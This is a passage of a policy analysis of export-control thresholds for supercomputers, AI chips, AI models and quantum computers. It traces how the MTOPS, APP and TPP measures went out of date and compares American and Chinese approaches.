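The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. The Bureau of Export Administration (2002), renamed BIS that year, attributed the last increase to rapid advances in computing.

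Officials raised the limits because they thought they could no longer control the machines, even though the machines still had military uses. In *Export Controls*, Senate testimony for Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), Johnson (2000) pointed out that the president's 1999 report had found militarily significant uses in the performance range he was releasing from control. Engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter, later the F-35, on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second). By early 2000 American companies could sell such machines to military buyers in Russia and China without a licence.

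The limits also applied only to individual machines, while laboratories were learning to link many cheap ones. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the newest limit of 28,000. A computing centre in India on the Entity List advertised a design built from linked workstations. Clusters were harder to run than single supercomputers because operators had to schedule jobs and move data by hand, but Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that the skills to build them were available worldwide. GAO called the control system ineffective and the MTOPS measure "outdated and invalid". The formula depended almost entirely on processor speed and left out memory and the connections between components, so real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

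The president's August 2000 report to Congress mentioned 22 of the 172 military applications that a study for the Defense and Commerce departments had listed as running on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. The administration had set the threshold at 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001. The 2002 increase rested on a similar forecast for 32-processor machines, but GAO found that this market "has not materialized", IT World Canada reported. Only one of the ten companies that GAO surveyed had such a machine.

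The government replaced the formula in April 2006, more than five years after GAO had called it invalid. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced Adjusted Peak Performance, which the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had agreed on the previous December:

adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second)

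The rule multiplies a computer's speed by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for others. BIS set the limit at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so a cluster of ordinary processors could reach 2.5 trillion operations per second without a licence, but a vector machine only about 0.83 trillion. BIS wanted to keep control of specialised machines and release the kind that Chinese laboratories were already building.

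When BIS switched to the new unit, the regulations still contained outdated thresholds elsewhere. One procedural section had a cut-off of 500 MTOPS, which officials had repeatedly overlooked while raising the main limit. Another entry started at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of the Intel 386, a processor from 1985. BIS converted that threshold to the new unit without raising it.

Adjusted Peak Performance is still on the control list, and governments have had to raise its limit too. Wassenaar members agreed to an increase in December 2009, but the US president had to report to Congress before the US could adopt it, which he did in February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The limit doubled to 1.5 that year and has since reached 70.

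The measure also no longer identifies the chips that matter most. In 2006 BIS left out calculations on short numbers, because cheap processors did them so well that counting them inflated the ratings of ordinary computers. AI later came to depend on those calculations. An H200 performs about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives at most 31 on the 2006 scale, so a computer with one H200 is far below the limit of 70. Total processing performance (TPP), which BIS adopted for AI chips in 2022, uses the number length that gives the highest score. BIS had good reason for both choices, because the use that worried it had changed.

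### Products designed to fit

A published threshold gives makers a reason to design products that fall below it, as with the A800, H800 and H20 chips, or to sell quantum computers with 99 qubits instead of 100. Manufacturers could also stay below the limit in the supercomputer rules by shipping a computer with four processor slots and only one processor, and the buyer could add three uncontrolled processors later. One proposal that GAO collected was to rate each machine by its maximum performance after upgrades. Critics replied that buyers could still link several machines, or install processors that did not exist at the time of sale.

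A control can still work when a maker designs a product to fit under its limit. If the limit forces the maker to remove something the buyer needs, the buyer gets a worse machine, which is the purpose of the control. The limit fails when an unmeasured feature makes up for the missing one, as memory bandwidth did in the H20. Regulators can measure more features, but each addition makes the rule harder to write or apply. BIS wrote in 2006 that proposals to include memory or connection speed in the computer formula had raised problems of definition or had required more confidential data from manufacturers. By January 2026 it was using memory bandwidth for AI chips, whose makers publish the figure. Measuring more features is therefore practical for a standard product with a data sheet, but much less practical for quantum computers, which differ in kind from one maker to the next.

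### Ordinary progress

Consumer products exceeded the 4,800 TPP limit on AI chips in the month BIS introduced it, although the control did not apply to gaming cards until 2023.

| Nvidia gaming card | Release | Approximate TPP |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 2020 | 2,300 |
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 5,300 |
| RTX 5080 | January 2025 | 3,600 |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 6,700 |

The RTX 5080 is one step below Nvidia's best gaming card. Its predecessor had a total processing performance of about 3,100, so two more improvements of the same size would bring this cheaper class of card to the export limit. BIS could raise the limit for consumer cards, but buyers can put gaming cards in servers, and people already smuggle them.

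Quantum computers are approaching the same point. IBM's planned 520-qubit chip will come under 4A906 if its average gate error is 0.004 or lower, and Google's smaller Willow chip already has a lower error than that. The entry was written for unusually sophisticated machines, but within a few years it may cover the standard products of every large maker. This would affect few sales at first, since few customers buy whole machines, but each sale outside the countries that qualify for License Exception IEC would need a license application.

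Limits on AI models go out of date faster. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Ansari notes that the computing used for leading models has doubled about every six months and grown 350-million-fold over 13 years. At that rate, leading models use 16 times as much computing after two years. The Act lets officials update the figure but contains no formula for doing so. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly.

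### Better algorithms

A fixed limit becomes too strict as hardware improves and too loose as algorithms improve, because people learn to do more with a machine that the limit allows. Code-breaking is the clearest example. The table gives published estimates of the quantum computer needed to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, and 256-bit elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much web traffic and Bitcoin.

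| Estimate by | Year | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin Fowler and colleagues | 2012 | RSA, 2,000 bits | About 1 billion | About a day |
| Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå | 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Craig Gidney | 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Iceberg Quantum | 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month |
| Mark Webber and colleagues | 2022 | Elliptic curve | 317 million | 1 hour |
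| Google | 2026 | Elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Caltech and Oratomic | 2026 | Elliptic curve | 26,000 | A few days |

These estimates are for machines that nobody has built. Most assume one failed gate in a thousand, which the best current hardware already achieves, so the estimates have fallen mostly because of better theory. Researchers found ways to run Shor's algorithm with fewer logical qubits and to store idle ones more compactly. The estimates by Iceberg Quantum, an Australian start-up, and by Caltech with its spin-out Oratomic also depend on error-correcting codes that check groups of distant qubits. Those codes need far fewer physical qubits than the surface code, but a superconducting chip whose qubits interact only with their neighbours can't run them easily. Neutral atoms can, because lasers can move them, but operations on them are much slower. The Caltech team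 calculated that 10,000 atoms could be enough if the computation ran for longer.

In 2012, a machine with 2,000 qubits, where BIS's top band starts, would have been about 500,000 times too small to break RSA. By 2026 it was at most 50 times too small for RSA, and 13 times too small for elliptic curves. 4A906 did not exist in 2012, but if officials had set a limit then based on the danger of code-breaking, they might reasonably have chosen a million qubits. That limit would now miss several of the designs in the table.

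4A906 avoids this failure because its limits are so low. Google estimates that a code-breaking machine needs about 1,200 logical qubits, and no error-correcting code can store them in fewer physical qubits. At the assumed error rate, 4A906 covers every machine with at least 100 physical qubits. A code-breaking machine could fall outside the entry only if algorithms came to need less than a tenth as many logical qubits. But the gap between the point at which a machine needs a licence and the point at which it becomes dangerous has shrunk, so governments have less time to notice an export they regret.

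AI developers have made comparable gains. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that training a network to match the best image-recognition system of 2012 took 44 times less computing in 2019 than it had in 2012. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, mostly at the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the computing a language model needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen months.

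If the computing needed for a given AI result has kept halving every eight months since BIS set its limit of 4,800 TPP in October 2022, the same result would take about 76 times less computing after 50 months. To hold a Chinese developer with a fixed number of chips at the same level of AI performance, BIS would have had to lower the limit to about 63 TPP. By comparison, a recent phone whose processor does 35 trillion 8-bit operations per second has a TPP of 280. Even at the slowest rate in the estimate, the limit would have had to fall to about 400.

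No government will license phones, so a chip limit can't hold AI capability at a fixed level. It can still preserve a lead, because a developer with more chips can usually use the same improved algorithms. Whether a threshold is accurate therefore depends on its purpose:

| Purpose of the limit | When hardware improves | When algorithms improve |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only the most advanced machines | The limit must rise | No change |
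| Cover every machine able to do a certain harm | No change | The limit must fall |
| Keep a rival at a set distance behind | The limit must rise with the leader's best product | Little change if both sides have the algorithms |

BIS has pursued all three purposes with AI chips at different times. Its limit of 4,800 was 30 per cent of the total processing performance (TPP) of the best Nvidia chip in late 2022 but only 13 per cent of the B200's, so the restriction became much tighter without any new decision. BIS described 4A906, its control on quantum computers, as based on technological sophistication, which would mean raising the limit over time. The control is also supported by the fear of code-breaking, which would mean lowering it.

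### Harm by another route

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithms, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards. The *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048.

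Officials had expected new attacks on encryption to come from quantum computers, and the control on those machines doesn't affect an AI model running on ordinary chips. The chip limits don't help much either, since these models belonged to American companies. Shor's method remains the more complete threat, so there is still reason to control quantum computers, but the discovery makes the move to post-quantum encryption more urgent. Once banks, governments and websites have made that move, a foreign quantum computer could read old recorded messages but few new ones. The figures in 4A906 would stay the same, although much of the harm they are meant to prevent would be gone.

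In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that the AI controls have always had this weakness. They point to Ukraine's military, which runs models with a few million weights on small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. That implies a TPP of about 1,100, well below the 1,600 at which 3A090 starts. They also cite a Chinese image dataset for training software to find the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. Neither use needs a large language model or a controlled chip.

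These examples show that chip limits miss some of the most immediate military uses of AI. The limits may still be useful, because BIS also named uses that take a lot of computing, such as weapons design and intelligence analysis. A limit low enough to cover a Jetson would also cover components of robots, cameras and cars, and would be very hard to enforce.

### The case for a number

Under a published threshold, all exporters face the same rule and can plan ahead. Dealers in Osaka and Dallas can calculate the same TPP for an H200 from its data sheet. In April 2025, by contrast, the US government restricted the H20 by private letter. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson made the same argument for China's own controls in October 2026, saying that specific indicators gave companies a clear compliance boundary.

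Computing power is also easier to regulate than the other inputs to AI. Ansari lists three reasons from earlier research: large training runs use enough electricity and equipment to be noticed, governments can withhold chips, and officials can count operations. These reasons don't apply well to data or algorithms, which anyone can copy, and they apply only partly to quantum computers, because nobody can confirm gate error at a border.

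Gupta and Reddie argue that a measure can replace the danger it was meant to track. Once companies know the measure, they optimise for it, and its connection with the danger weakens. They also object on political grounds that BIS never settled what "weaponization" of AI meant, so it did not have to produce evidence when it changed the limits, and the decision on the H200 became a negotiation about industry. They propose defining weaponization by what a system can do or what its user intends, and testing AI systems on regularly updated benchmarks.

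The limits have moved for reasons other than danger, but the proposed definition would not obviously have prevented this. BIS listed specific military uses in October 2022 and relaxed the policy in 2026 without disputing them. The definition is also very broad, since it includes any system with the immediate capability to create an "asymmetric advantage in conflict", which is the purpose of most military equipment. Benchmarks also require a finished AI system, and a chip has no AI capability of its own to test, so regular testing suits controls on models far better than controls on chips.

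A published number also makes errors visible. GAO could show that the supercomputer controls were failing because the government had published a limit of 28,000 MTOPS, which anyone could compare with a 70,000 MTOPS cluster. Nobody can check an official's private judgement this way. In *Part III* of a series on security hardware for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) take a similar view of the limits that an international agreement would need. They consider technical thresholds always imperfect but still feasible, and say that governments should monitor and renegotiate them.

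Thresholds can be revised, but this can take years. BIS could rewrite the chip test about a year after introducing it because it did not need anyone else's agreement. Replacing the discredited supercomputer formula took over five years, partly because BIS first had to find a better one and get it approved under the Wassenaar Arrangement. The quantum limits also depend on several governments, and none of them has said when it will reconsider the figures.

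### Several tests, any one of which is enough

China's October 2026 draft on AI exports deals differently with thresholds going out of date. In their joint announcement no. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Comments closed on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer or license a listed technology abroad, or pass control of its owner to a foreign party.

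荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a feature in a Chinese magazine, sets out the technical tests. A large model's core technology is restricted if it meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters (another word for weights)
- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world

The Biden administration used the same 10^26 figure for model weights in its abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. The ranking test adjusts as the technology advances, without needing an amendment. It also covers models that reach the frontier with clever algorithms and little computing power. According to 荣, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the size limit but ranks in the top ten.

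Combining tests reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other. Suppose that each of three tests misses 20 per cent of the models that should need a licence and wrongly includes 10 per cent of the others, and that their mistakes are independent. If meeting any one test is enough, the rule misses only 0.8 per cent but wrongly includes 27 per cent. If a model must meet all three, the rule wrongly includes 0.1 per cent but misses 49 per cent. The mistakes of real tests overlap, so the actual differences would be smaller. 4A906 requires a model to meet its tests together, so a maker can escape it by holding down either the number of qubits or the accuracy. Since 2023, meeting any one test has been enough for a chip to fall under 3A090.a, the main chip group.

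The result of the ranking test depends on who does the ranking, and a model can leave the top ten a month after a company applies for a licence, or enter it after a company has sold the technology without one. The fixed figures will also cover more and more ordinary models, as the European one does. The draft's tests for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, may become outdated fastest. For example, they restrict technology that lets 60 agents work together or one agent use 200 outside tools, at stated levels of accuracy. Separate tests for fast decision-making require a system to meet several conditions at once, including beating 90 per cent of human players at a standard game. 荣 notes that systems by NetEase and Tencent already beat 99 per cent of players at commercial games, so the technology behind an entertainment product could need a licence.

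For now, the exemptions matter more than the numerical limits. The draft does not cover models that their developers have already published, and publishing a new model would qualify for an automatic licence, according to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) by 财新网, the business news site Caixin. Three of the four models 荣 compares with the limits have open versions, so only Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 would clearly face the restriction. The draft also does not cover use over the internet through an app or a programming interface, a gap that remains in the American quantum controls too. The ministries promised to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced.

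### Other tools and where they fit

End-use rules restrict what a buyer does with a product, whatever its specifications, so technical progress doesn't make them out of date. But they depend on knowing what happens after delivery. Johnson told the Senate that American inspections of exported computers could confirm where a machine was but not what it was doing, and that the Commerce Department had made no such visits in China before an arrangement in June 1998. The same limitation applies to AI chips, because a server can switch from running a shopping site to running a military model within a day. End-use rules fit quantum computers better, because makers have few customers and stay involved after delivery.

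Lists of named buyers work better for quantum technology than for AI chips. A few dozen Chinese institutions do most of the country's advanced quantum research, and officials can identify them from their publications. A list of those institutions stays accurate when a laboratory switches from superconducting circuits to atoms. AI chips have thousands of possible buyers, and a smuggler can set up a new company in a week. For chips, the headquarters test works better than any list because it applies to companies that BIS has not identified.

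Controls on inputs age more slowly than controls on finished products if the limit follows a physical boundary. The wavelength limit on lithography machines separates extreme ultraviolet machines from all others, and it will still do so as chips improve. The limit on high-bandwidth memory similarly separates it from ordinary memory, at least until ordinary memory reaches three or four times its current bandwidth density. By contrast, the limit on cryogenic refrigerators falls in the middle of the normal product range, and China now has its own manufacturers. Input controls are therefore the most durable tool for AI chips and a modest one for quantum computers, with pulse-tube coolers the main exception.

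Some of GAO's experts in 2000 wanted limits that would adjust automatically. One idea was to release a processor from controls once American companies had sold a certain number at home, perhaps 100 or 500. Another was to require licences only for computers powerful enough to be on the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest machines. Critics said that sales figures were unreliable and had nothing to do with national security. BIS's January 2026 cap on chip exports to China, at half of what US customers have received, resembles the first idea and is open to the same criticism. Self-adjusting limits suit a policy of keeping a rival behind, but they would release dangerous machines as soon as those machines became common.

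The history of supercomputer controls also shows that regular review isn't enough unless officials judge the threshold against a stated harm. From 1998, Congress required a report for every change to the threshold, and officials filled the reports with manufacturers' forecasts. Officials would do better to start with the uses their government fears and work out what machine each one now requires, as researchers have already done for code-breaking.

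AI chips still need a published threshold because they are standard, numerous and easy to resell. BIS would do best to set it as a share of the leading chip's performance and revise it every year, with controls on inputs as the more lasting barrier. For quantum computers, a low and simple limit is good enough for now because it covers every plausible code-breaking machine, and restrictions on named buyers and end-use checks can handle much of the rest. The governments that share this limit could agree that it lapses every two years, say, unless they publish a reason to keep it.
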